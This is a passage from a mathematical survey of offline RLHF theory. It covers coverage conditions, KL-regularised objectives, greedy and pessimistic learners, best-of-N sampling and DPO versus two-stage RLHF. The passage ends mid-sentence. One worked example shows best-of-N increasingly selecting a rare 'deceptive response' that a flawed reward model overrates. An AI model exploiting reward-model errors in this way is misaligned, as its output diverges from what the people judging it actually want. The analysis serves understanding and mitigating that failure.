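When the data record a noisy total score instead of a comparison, they prove that the dependence on $H$ and $n$ is the best possible. Even with good coverage, a learner may need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ sequences, whereas the known lower bound with a separate reward for every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The hard case has one state per step and two actions, so the extra factor of $H$ comes entirely from adding the step rewards together.

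Per-step coverage helps only when different histories lead to the same state. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the state is all the text so far. The per-step ratio at the last token is therefore the density ratio of the complete response, and splitting the response into steps doesn't help.

Zhan and colleagues analyse judges who compare two individual actions in the same state by the total reward that would follow each if every later choice were optimal. Greedy learning is then enough, provided that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare. The data must cover the states that the optimal policy visits, and one of the two compared actions must come from a source that tries every action. How much noise in the judges' choices harms learning depends on how much a single action can matter, which may be much less than the total reward.

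Coverage is also insufficient for some objectives. Suppose a sequence succeeds only if all $H$ steps succeed, and the data record success or failure for the whole sequence. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ sequences, even with deterministic transitions and a per-step ratio of at most 2. With 20 steps, their bound requires more than 260,000 sequences to bring the expected suboptimality below $1/8$.

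## Aiming only at policies close to the reference model

Pessimism protects a learner whose policy could end up far from the data. An alternative is to aim only at policies close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference policy's own responses already cover such policies to some extent, so greedy learning may be good enough. One version includes the KL penalty in the objective. Another restricts the policy to choosing among responses newly sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

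### The penalty as part of the goal

In the earlier example, the reference probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.2$, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the third response's weight by $e^5\approx148$, so the weights become 0.50, 0.49 and 1.48. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the third response its 60% probability and density ratio of 60.

This policy scores 0.18 on the regularised objective $J_\beta$. A policy that always gives the third response, which is the best one, earns the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence is $\log 100\approx4.6$, so it scores only 0.08.

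The penalty also limits how far the learned policy can move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ when the reward estimate is wrong. The earlier limit of $e^{R/\beta}$ on density ratios holds for the optimal policy under any reward between 0 and $R$, true or estimated. This gives a form of global coverage without any assumption about $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $R=1$, the limit is 2.7 for $\beta=1$ and 148 for $\beta=0.2$, but about 485 million for $\beta=0.05$.

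The limit depends on the estimated rewards being bounded. A developer can bound a reward model's scores by clipping them. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, point out that DPO's implicit reward has no built-in bound.

### Why small reward errors cost so little

The formula that gave us $\pi^*$ also gives the exact cost of missing it. For any policy $\hat\pi$,

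$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and curves upwards around that point, so a small departure from $\pi^*$ produces a divergence proportional to the square of the departure.

Suppose the learner overestimates the third reward by 0.1. Its policy then gives the third response 71% of the probability instead of 60% and loses 0.0055. Halving the error to 0.05 cuts the loss to about a quarter, 0.0014. Earlier analyses bounded the loss by the error in valuing $\pi^*$ plus the error in valuing $\hat\pi$. For a reward error of 0.1, this sum is 0.13, more than twenty times the true loss.

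Zhao, Ye and colleagues turned this curvature into a bound on what greedy learning loses:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_f}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\pi_f$ is the KL-regularised optimum for some weighted average of $\hat r$ and $r^*$. The mean squared error of a fitted reward falls as $1/n$, so the suboptimality does too. Earlier bounds used the square root of this error and fell only as $1/\sqrt n$. To reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, the learner therefore needs a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. In the example, by a rough calculation, the expected loss of greedy learning is 0.0015 for 100,000 comparisons and 0.00015 for a million.

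The bound still has a coverage problem, because it measures the error on responses from $\pi_f$ and the comparisons control it on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Zhao, Ye and colleagues solve this with a second round of labels. The learner first fits a reward to comparisons from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then generates responses with the resulting policy, has the judge compare some of those, and fits again. The first round has to be large enough to bring the reward error below $\beta$ on every response. Then $\pi_f$ can favour a response over the intermediate policy by a factor of at most $e^4$, so the new comparisons cover it. For rewards up to $B$, the two rounds require about

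$$\frac{D^2}{\beta^2}\,e^{B}\log|\mathcal R| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\,e^{B}\log|\mathcal R|$$

comparisons, ignoring constants. The coefficient $D^2$ is the largest squared error a candidate reward could have on one response, divided by its mean squared error on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (Both errors ignore the part that depends only on the prompt.)

Coverage therefore affects only the size of the first round. With $D^2=100$, $\beta=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the sizes of the two rounds are proportional to 2,500 and 5,000. In the paper's other theorem, which uses the density ratios of policies within a certain KL distance of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, coverage multiplies the whole requirement. With the same $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$, a coverage coefficient of 100 would make that requirement proportional to 500,000.

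These upper bounds don't apply to a frozen dataset, since the second round collects new judgements, but the paper's lower bound does. Even with good coverage, every method needs at least the smaller of $\log|\mathcal R|/(\beta\varepsilon)$ and $\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons on some problem, up to a constant. The first expression, the fast rate, is smaller only when the target accuracy $\varepsilon$ is below the KL weight $\beta$.

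### Greedy learning from frozen comparisons

Wu, Yang and colleagues removed the second round in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (October 2025). Their learner fits a reward to the fixed comparisons by maximum likelihood and outputs the KL-regularised optimal policy for that reward, without pessimism.

An error that is the same for every response to a prompt does not change $\pi_f$, so we can replace the mean squared error in the bound above with the variance of the error. That variance is half the mean squared error in the reward gap between two independent draws from $\pi_f$. With rewards between 0 and 1, each draw is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely under $\pi_f$ as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a pair is at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times as likely. The suboptimality is then at most $e^{2/\beta}/(2\beta)$ times the mean squared gap error on pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,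 which maximum likelihood makes small.

Their theorem has this form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, greedy learning comes within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi^*$ if

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{6\,e^{2/\beta+1}}{\beta}\;C_{\text{data}}\;\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The coefficient $C_{\text{data}}$ is the largest factor by which a pair is more likely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ than in the data. It equals 1 when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote the pairs. (The paper defines it by the frequencies in the dataset itself, which would make it infinite whenever a possible response is missing, but the proof for general preferences treats these as sampling probabilities.)

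Wu and colleagues describe the condition as single-policy coverage, but that policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ accounts for covering everything the learner might output. With a million candidate rewards, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem requires about 200,000 comparisons for $\beta=1$, 3 billion for $\beta=0.2$, and about 130 trillion for $\beta=0.1$.

The paper leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small example shows that greedy learning can't avoid it entirely. Suppose every response has reward 0, so that $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and coverage of the target is perfect. The learner also considers a second reward function, which gives reward 1 to a rare response with reference probability $e^{-1/\beta}$. If no pair contains that response, both reward functions fit the data equally well. A learner that picks the wrong one gives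 the rare response about half the probability and loses about $0.5-0.7\beta$. For $\beta=0.1$ the loss is 0.43, and with 1,000 comparisons there is a 91% chance that the response never appears. The learner needs on the order of $e^{1/\beta}$ comparisons to be likely to see it. A pessimistic learner would assume that the unseen response is bad and stay near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Wu and colleagues also ran simulations, with six responses and $\beta=1$, in which greedy learning did nearly as well as methods that explore deliberately. But these learners collected new comparisons as they went, and with $\beta=1$ no density ratio could exceed 2.7, so the results provide little evidence about learning from a fixed dataset or with small $\beta$.

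The same paper proves a $1/\varepsilon$ rate for judges whose preferences no reward function explains. This is consistent with the earlier result that no algorithm can find a minimax winner from single-policy coverage alone. In that counterexample, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produced only A and B, and the problem was a rival policy that produced C. When both players are subject to a KL penalty, a rival that produces C incurs an infinite penalty, so the learner has to do well only against rivals that choose between A and B. The guarantee becomes very weak as $\beta$ falls, because its largest term contains $e^{8/\beta}$. For $\beta=0.2$, the multiplier on $\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)/\varepsilon$ is about $10^{21}$, where $\mathcal P$ is the set of candidate preference models.

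### What pessimism still adds

Pessimism can remove the exponential factor. If the learner underestimates every reward, by varying amounts, moving from $\pi^*$ towards $\hat\pi$ shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The mean squared error under $\pi_f$, which lies between the two policies, is therefore no greater than under $\pi^*$, so the data need to cover only $\pi^*$.

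Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, have worked out the best possible rates for a simpler kind of data, in which the learner observes a noisy reward for each response. Their method, a version of an algorithm called KL-PCB, averages the observed rewards of each response to each prompt. It subtracts a penalty that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations, and puts the result into the exponential formula for $\pi^*$. Let $K$ be the number of prompt–response pairs and $C^{\pi^*}_\infty$ the largest density ratio of $\pi^*$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring logarithms, the suboptimality is of order

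$$\frac{K\,C^{\pi^*}_\infty}{\beta n}\quad\text{if }\beta\ge\sqrt{\frac{K\,C^{\pi^*}_\infty}{n}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{K\,C^{\pi^*}_\infty}{n}}\quad\text{if }\beta\text{ is smaller}.$$

They prove matching lower bounds in both ranges. Both rates equal $\beta$ when $n=K C^{\pi^*}_\infty/\beta^2$, which is where they meet. In the three-response example with $\beta=0.2$, $K C^{\pi^*}_\infty$ is $3\times60=180$, so the fast rate would begin at around 4,500 observations. With $\beta=0.05$, the third response has nearly all the probability, $K C^{\pi^*}_\infty$ is 300, and the fast rate begins at around 120,000 observations.

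The factor $K$ is surprising because the best rate for raw reward depends on the number of prompts but not on the number of responses. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces 90 responses equally often and 30 of them tie for best. A learner that maximises only raw reward can choose any one of the 30, which gives a density ratio of 90. The KL-regularised optimum spreads its probability over all 30 even as $\beta$ approaches zero, so its ratio is only 3. A coverage coefficient of 3 understates the difficulty of telling 90 responses apart, so the number of responses has to enter the rate separately. When $\beta$ is large, the reason is simpler. The optimal policy gives every response appreciable probability, so an error in estimating any response's reward makes the learned policy worse.

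The direction of the KL penalty matters too. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which penalizes a policy for dropping responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives. The supervised loss that some authors add to DPO amounts to the same penalty. With this penalty, the optimal policy is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/(\lambda_x-r^*(x,y))$, where $\lambda_x$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

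With this penalty, $\beta$ alone no longer limits the density ratio. Suppose the best response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, all others have reward 0, and $\beta=0.2$. The optimal policy gives the best response a probability of 0.015% under the usual KL penalty and 80% under the forward penalty, where the density ratio is 800,000. The argument for greedy learning therefore fails, but a pessimistic method still achieves the $1/\varepsilon$ rate from observed rewards if the data cover the optimal policy. The slow rate returns when $\beta$ is small.

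*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves bounds for the same algorithm with and without pessimism, for tasks with $H$ steps and an observed reward at each step. Both bounds have the $1/\varepsilon$ rate, but the one without pessimism has an extra factor of $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, which is about $10^{13}$ for $H=5$ and $\beta=1$.

| Source | Feedback | Learner | Samples for accuracy $\varepsilon$ |
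|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Ye and colleagues | Comparisons, partly new | Greedy, two rounds | $(D^2/\beta^2+1/(\beta\varepsilon))\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert$ |
| Wu and colleagues | Frozen comparisons | Greedy | $e^{2/\beta}\,C_{\text{data}}\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
| Ji and colleagues | Frozen observed rewards | Pessimistic | $K C^{\pi^*}_\infty/(\beta\varepsilon)$, or $K C^{\pi^*}_\infty/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon>\beta$ |
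| Zhao, Ji and colleagues | Frozen observed rewards | Pessimistic, forward KL | $K (C^{\pi^*}_\infty)^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |

The table leaves out constants, other logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the rewards. Wu and colleagues report that an earlier pessimistic method by Qingyue Zhao and colleagues also achieves the $1/\varepsilon$ rate for frozen comparisons. But the matching upper and lower bounds of Ji and colleagues are for observed rewards, and the 2024 lower bound for comparisons doesn't show how the amount of data needed grows with coverage. The best possible dependence on coverage and $\beta$ together is therefore less certain for comparisons.

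### Near-optimal for one goal, far from optimal for another

In the example with $\beta=0.2$, a learner that finds $\pi^*$ exactly has zero suboptimality on $J_\beta$, but its expected raw reward is 0.60, while a policy that always gives the third response would get 1. Increasing $\beta$ makes the guarantee easier to achieve but reduces the improvement it guarantees. With $\beta=1$, the expected raw reward of $\pi^*$ would be below 0.03.

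Whether this is a fault depends on what the penalty is for. If a developer values closeness to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for its own sake, perhaps because that model is fluent in ways the judge doesn't notice, then $J_\beta$ is the right goal. If the penalty only serves to keep the learner away from responses whose rewards it can't estimate, then raw reward is the right goal, and we have to ask how small $\beta$ must be.

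Since $\pi^*$ maximises $J_\beta$, any comparison policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If $\pi$ always gives a response that has probability $p$ under the reference policy, the last term is $\beta\log(1/p)$. Reducing this term to $\varepsilon$ requires $\beta=\varepsilon/\log(1/p)$, which makes the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ in the greedy theorem equal to $(1/p)^{2/\varepsilon}$. With $p=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor is $10^{40}$.

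The pessimistic rate for observed rewards is much better. Substituting the same $\beta$ into $K C^{\pi^*}_\infty/(\beta\varepsilon)$ gives $K C^{\pi^*}_\infty\log(1/p)/\varepsilon^2$, which has no exponential but does have the $1/\varepsilon^2$ of ordinary offline learning. The fast rate therefore depends on holding $\beta$ fixed as the accuracy required on the regularised objective increases, and a developer who wants ever greater accuracy in raw reward can't hold $\beta$ fixed. This choice of $\beta$ is conservative, since in the example $\beta\approx0.15$ is already small enough to reduce the raw loss of $\pi^*$ to 0.1.

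### Choosing among the reference policy's own samples

A policy can also stay close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ without further training. Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses to a prompt from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. It needs no new judgements, so it can rely entirely on a reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons.

Best-of-$N$ can return a response only if it is among the $N$ samples. The chance that a given response appears is at most $N$ times its reference probability, so

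$$\frac{\pi_N(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;N,$$

where $\pi_N$ is the policy that best-of-$N$ carries out. The limit holds for any reward model, however bad. In the three-response example with correct rewards, best-of-91 returns the third response whenever it appears, which is 60% of the time. If it breaks ties at random, this is almost exactly the KL-regularised optimum for $\beta=0.2$.

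Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse what happens when the reward model is imperfect and the goal is raw reward. Let $\varepsilon_r$ be its root-mean-square error on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They consider every method that can sample from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and see each sample's reference probability and estimated reward. For any coverage level $C\ge16$ that some policy reaches, each such method loses at least

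$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_r$$

against some policy with average density ratio at most $C$, for some true reward and reward model with that error. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon_r=0.1$, the loss is at least 0.25. Drawing more samples cannot reduce it. The bound treats the reward model as given, so it doesn't apply to a learner that goes back to the comparisons for more information.

Best-of-$N$ can match this limit up to logarithms, but only for comparison policies whose largest density ratio is small, and only with the right $N$. A short argument shows why $N$ matters. Suppose $\pi$ has largest density ratio $M$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1. By accepting each sample with probability $\pi(y\mid x)/(M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, we could extract a response distributed exactly as $\pi$ from the $N$ samples, except with probability at most $e^{-N/M}$. Best-of-$N$ picks a response with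 at least as high an estimated reward. Adding the errors in valuing the two policies gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_N)\;\le\;e^{-N/M}+\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon_r+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon_r.$$

The first term falls quickly once $N$ exceeds $M$, but the last keeps growing. With $M=C^\pi=100$ and $\varepsilon_r=0.01$, the bound reaches its minimum of about 0.32 near $N=350$. By $N=10{,}000$ it exceeds 1 and is vacuous.

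This growth can be real. Suppose that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes a good response 1% of the time and a deceptive response 0.01% of the time. The good response has reward 0.9, and all other responses, including the deceptive one, have reward 0. The reward model scores the deceptive response 1 and every other response correctly, so its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Best-of-300 usually draws the good response and seldom the deceptive one, so its expected reward is 0.83. At $N=30{,}000$, the deceptive response appears 95% of the time and is always chosen when it does, so the expected reward falls to 0.04. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-$N$ can deteriorate like this once $N$ passes a threshold. They also found that accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems first rose with $N$ and then fell.

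Their remedy applies the $\chi^2$ penalty when the model answers. The target policy maximises estimated reward minus $\beta$ times the $\chi^2$-divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so its density ratio is

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda_x}{\beta}\right\}.$$

Again, $\lambda_x$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm draws samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and accepts each with a probability proportional to this ratio. Once there are enough samples to imitate the target policy, further samples don't change the result.

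In the example, $\beta=0.005$ gives $\lambda_x\approx0.41$. The good response then gets 98.8% of the probability and the deceptive one 1.2%, for an expected reward of 0.89 however large $N$ becomes. The deceptive response has the higher ratio, but it is so rare that it gains little probability. This result still depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.05$ the good response gets only 19% of the probability, and with $\beta=0.00001$ the deceptive one gets all of it. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, with suitable regularisation, the algorithm matches their lower bound up to constants, including for policies with a small average density ratio but a large maximum.

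### When the data can teach a learner to choose

These results take the reward model's accuracy as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask instead which classes of reward make it possible to learn from data alone how to choose.

Their setting is simpler in one respect, because each response is either acceptable (reward 1) or not (reward 0). For almost every prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives an acceptable response with probability at least $\gamma$. Each training prompt comes with a slate of $N$ independent responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, each labeled as acceptable or not. For a new prompt, the learner has to pick an acceptable response from a fresh slate of $N$.

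The labels give the learner more information than comparisons would. If a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with rewards 0 and 1, an acceptable response beats an unacceptable one only 73% of the time. A comparison also can't show that both responses are unacceptable. A positive result for labelled slates therefore doesn't necessarily hold for preference data.

The slate has to be large enough to contain something worth picking. The chance that it has no acceptable response is at most $(1-\gamma)^N\le e^{-\gamma N}$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$ if

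$$N\;\ge\;\frac1\gamma\log\frac1\varepsilon.$$

With $\gamma=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is 300 responses, and every training slate needs 300 labels. With $\gamma=10^{-6}$ and the same $\varepsilon$, it is about 3 million. A lower bound on $\gamma$ is a form of coverage condition, because the policy that samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ until it gets an acceptable response has a density ratio of at most $1/\gamma$.

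The learner must also be able to find an acceptable response in the slate. Hanneke and colleagues measure how hard this is by the alignment dimension of the reward class. The class shatters a set of triples, each with a prompt and two responses to it, if for every way of choosing one response from each triple, some reward in the class accepts all the chosen responses and rejects all the others. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

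For example, suppose there are two prompts, each with a formal and a casual response. If a judge might want either style on either prompt, there are four possible rewards:

| | Accepts on the first prompt | Accepts on the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | Formal | Formal |
| $r_2$ | Formal | Casual |
| $r_3$ | Casual | Formal |
| $r_4$ | Casual | Casual |

All four combinations occur, so the class shatters the two triples and has dimension 2. If the judge wants the same style everywhere, only $r_1$ and $r_4$ remain and the dimension is 1, because the label on one prompt determines the label on the other.

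The dimension can even be zero. Suppose the judge accepts any response below some unknown length. For two responses of different lengths, no reward in this class accepts the longer and rejects the shorter, so the class cannot shatter a single triple. The learner can always pick the shortest response, so it needs no labels and doesn't have to learn the length limit.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed for every $\gamma$ and every error rate, using finitely many slates of finite size, if and only if the alignment dimension is finite. The size and number of slates must not depend on the true reward, the distribution of prompts or the reference policy.

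If the dimension is infinite, no fixed number of training slates is always enough. Suppose the class shatters 1,000 triples with different prompts, all equally common, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes the two responses to each prompt equally often. If a coin flip decides which response to each prompt is acceptable, 100 training slates give no information about at least 900 of the prompts. The learner can only guess on those, so it picks an unacceptable response about 45% of the time overall. An infinite dimension allows the same construction with any number of triples.

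When the dimension is finite, the learner trains a comparator to predict which of two responses is acceptable, and then runs a tournament on the new slate. It is enough for the comparator to be right about every pair in which exactly one response is acceptable. An acceptable response can then lose only to another acceptable one, so the winner is acceptable whenever the slate contains an acceptable response.

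The result also applies to rewards based on features. Suppose the judge accepts a response when $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$ exceeds some threshold. To accept one response in a triple and reject the other, $\theta$ must have a positive inner product with the difference of their features. With $d$ features, weight vectors can produce every pattern of signs on at most $d$ such differences, so the alignment dimension is at most $d$. A small $d$ limits how much the learner must learn from the labels, but it doesn't reduce the slate size. A learner that chooses among samples can't select an excellent response until it has been sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, even if the features show that the response would be excellent.

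## Whether a separate reward model needs less coverage

The guarantees for greedy learning assume the learner fits a bounded reward and then outputs the exact KL-regularised optimum for it. Two-stage RLHF approximates this procedure. DPO fits the policy directly, so it produces no reward scores that a developer could bound. Song and colleagues argue that DPO therefore needs better coverage than two-stage RLHF, even when both learn from the same fixed set of comparisons.

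### The argument that nothing is lost

The case for DPO rests on an exact result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025). Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can produce, and suppose that the rewards the reward model can represent are exactly the implicit rewards $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of policies $\pi \in \Pi$. DPO and the first stage of two-stage RLHF then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they learn the same reward $\hat r$. DPO stops there, because $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of a policy in $\Pi$. Two-stage RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective under $\hat r$. By the exponential formula for the optimum, this is the policy whose implicit reward is $\hat r$, which is the one DPO already found.

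The theorem assumes that every optimisation reaches its exact optimum and that $\Pi$ contains the policy DPO would return if the policy class were unrestricted. It makes no assumption about coverage or $n$. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the two routes achieve the same expected reward when the reward and policy classes correspond in this way.

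New responses don't change this conclusion, because they add no new judgements. Swamy and colleagues appeal to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no computation on a dataset can add information about its source. On this view, the second stage of RLHF is an unnecessary step that takes a lot of computation. It needs a reward model, often another network that estimates values, and continual text generation, while DPO needs only the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

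However, if many rewards fit the data equally well, the theorem shows only that the two routes have the same set of solutions. It doesn't determine which solution either route will return, and some may be much worse than others.

### A policy that fits the data and leaves them

Song and colleagues compare the routes using two coverage conditions. Global coverage, in their version, means that some finite $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

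$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

Their weaker condition requires this only for policies near the reference policy. The KL ball of radius $\rho$ is the set of policies with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\rho$, and $C_\rho$ is the largest density ratio of any policy in the ball. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) had used this condition shortly before to analyze a variant of two-stage RLHF that starts some new responses from partial responses in the dataset.

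They show that DPO can fail without global coverage, using an example with one prompt and three responses, of which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces only the first two. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probability ½ each, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta=0.2$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ then gives $y_1$ a probability of about 0.7%, $y_2$ about 99.3%, and $y_3$ zero.

Now multiply the first two probabilities by $e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}$ and give what is left to $y_3$. With the right additive constant, the implicit reward of the new policy is too low by $\sqrt\varepsilon$ on both responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce, so its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is only $\varepsilon$. With $\sqrt\varepsilon=0.02$, the factor is $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$, and the policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 9.5%. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never produces $y_3$,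 the KL divergence is infinite and

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\infty.$$

(The printed proof inverts the normalising constant $Z$, but the argument works once this is corrected.)

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of compared responses, so this policy has the same expected loss as $\pi^*$. So does a policy that gives $y_3$ 99% of the probability and divides the rest between $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the correct ratio. To show that DPO can fail even without such extreme cases, Song and colleagues required the implicit reward itself to be accurate on the reference policy's responses, which is more than comparisons can ensure. An earlier counterexample by Xu and colleagues had allowed arbitrarily large reward errors and a judge who never makes a wrong choice.

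The infinite loss comes entirely from the penalty. If $y_3$ has reward 0, the expected raw reward falls only from 0.99 to 0.90. The proof also shows only that a bad policy exists among those that fit the data. It does not establish whether training would find that policy.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses squared error to fit the log-probability ratio of winner and loser, fails on the same construction. Its data also determine only the ratio of $\pi(y_1)$ to $\pi(y_2)$ and do not constrain $\pi(y_3)$.

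### What each route can guarantee

With global coverage, a DPO policy whose implicit reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ satisfies

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\le c\,C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

for some constant $c$. The proof starts from their earlier bound, which uses the error in the reward gap between a response from $\pi^*$ and one from the learned policy. Each of these responses is at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as likely as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the pair is at most $C_{\text{glo}}^2$ times as likely, and taking the square root of the mean squared error leaves a factor of $C_{\text{glo}}$. With reference probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 100. The earlier bound for greedy learning would give a factor of $2\sqrt{C_{\text{glo}}}$, which is only 20. (A policy class that is too small may never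 reach a small $\varepsilon$, however good the coverage.)

For two-stage RLHF, suppose that every score of the reward model lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ maximises the regularised objective for $\hat r$, so it scores at least as well as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which pays no penalty:

$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r].$$

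The two average scores differ by at most $2R'$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the divergence is at most 10. If the true rewards have the same limit, $\pi^*$ also lies in the ball of radius $\rho=2R'/\beta$. The proof for DPO then carries over with $C_\rho$ in place of $C_{\text{glo}}$:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le c\,C_\rho\sqrt\varepsilon.$$

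The KL ball is a subset of all policies, so $C_\rho$ never exceeds $C_{\text{glo}}$. Song and colleagues conclude that two-stage RLHF needs weaker coverage than DPO.

### Language models rarely have exact zeros

One objection is that the counterexample requires a response with zero reference probability. A language model's softmax gives every token, and hence every response, positive probability. If response length is limited, global coverage therefore holds for some finite constant, and no policy has infinite KL divergence.

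The failure can still be serious. Suppose that in the example the reference probability of $y_3$ is $10^{-30}$ instead of zero, its true reward is 0, and the policy still gives it 9.5%. On the regularised objective, this policy now scores about $-0.47$, compared with 0.86 for $\pi^*$ and 0.50 for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training has made the model worse, and no dataset of realistic size would contain a comparison that reveals it.

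Song and colleagues give another construction, which doesn't require any response to have zero reference probability. Suppose a response has reference probability $1/k^4$, its implicit reward is too high by $k$, and all other implicit rewards are correct. The mean squared error is $1/k^2$. With $k=10$, the response has a reference probability of one in 10,000 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1. Yet at $\beta=0.2$ and with true rewards between 0 and 1, the policy gives this response almost all the probability, because the error multiplies its weight by $e^{50}$. As $k$ grows, the average error approaches zero while the policy moves further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

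### Where the protection comes from

A second objection is that the comparison assumes bounded scores for the reward model but not for DPO's implicit reward. In the example with reference probability $10^{-30}$, a policy that gives $y_3$ a probability of 9.5% has an implicit reward of about 14 for it, although all true rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the reward model could also output that score, two-stage RLHF would give $y_3$ the same probability.

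Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail similarly if the reward model's scores were unbounded. They defend the assumption of bounded scores by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise them before reinforcement learning, whereas no standard policy class bounds DPO's implicit reward.

They also prove that the restriction can be applied to DPO. If we remove from $\Pi$ every policy with a KL divergence above $2R'/\beta$, and the remaining policies still fit the data, DPO gets the same guarantee as two-stage RLHF. The proof needs the KL limit and the fact that the learned policy is optimal for the reward it uses, which is true of every DPO policy and its implicit reward. The weaker coverage requirement therefore comes from restricting the policies, and a separate reward model is only one way to do that.

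A KL limit is a weak restriction, though. Song and colleagues point out that a policy within the limit can have a density ratio as large as $e^{\rho/\pi(y\mid x)}$. If $\rho=10$ and the policy gives a response 10% probability, this is $e^{100}$. Our bad policy has a KL divergence of about 6.9, so a limit of 10 doesn't exclude it. The theorem still holds, but $C_\rho$ is so large that the bound is meaningless.

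We can compare the restrictions for a response with reference probability $10^{-30}$, taking $\beta=0.2$ and $R'=1$:

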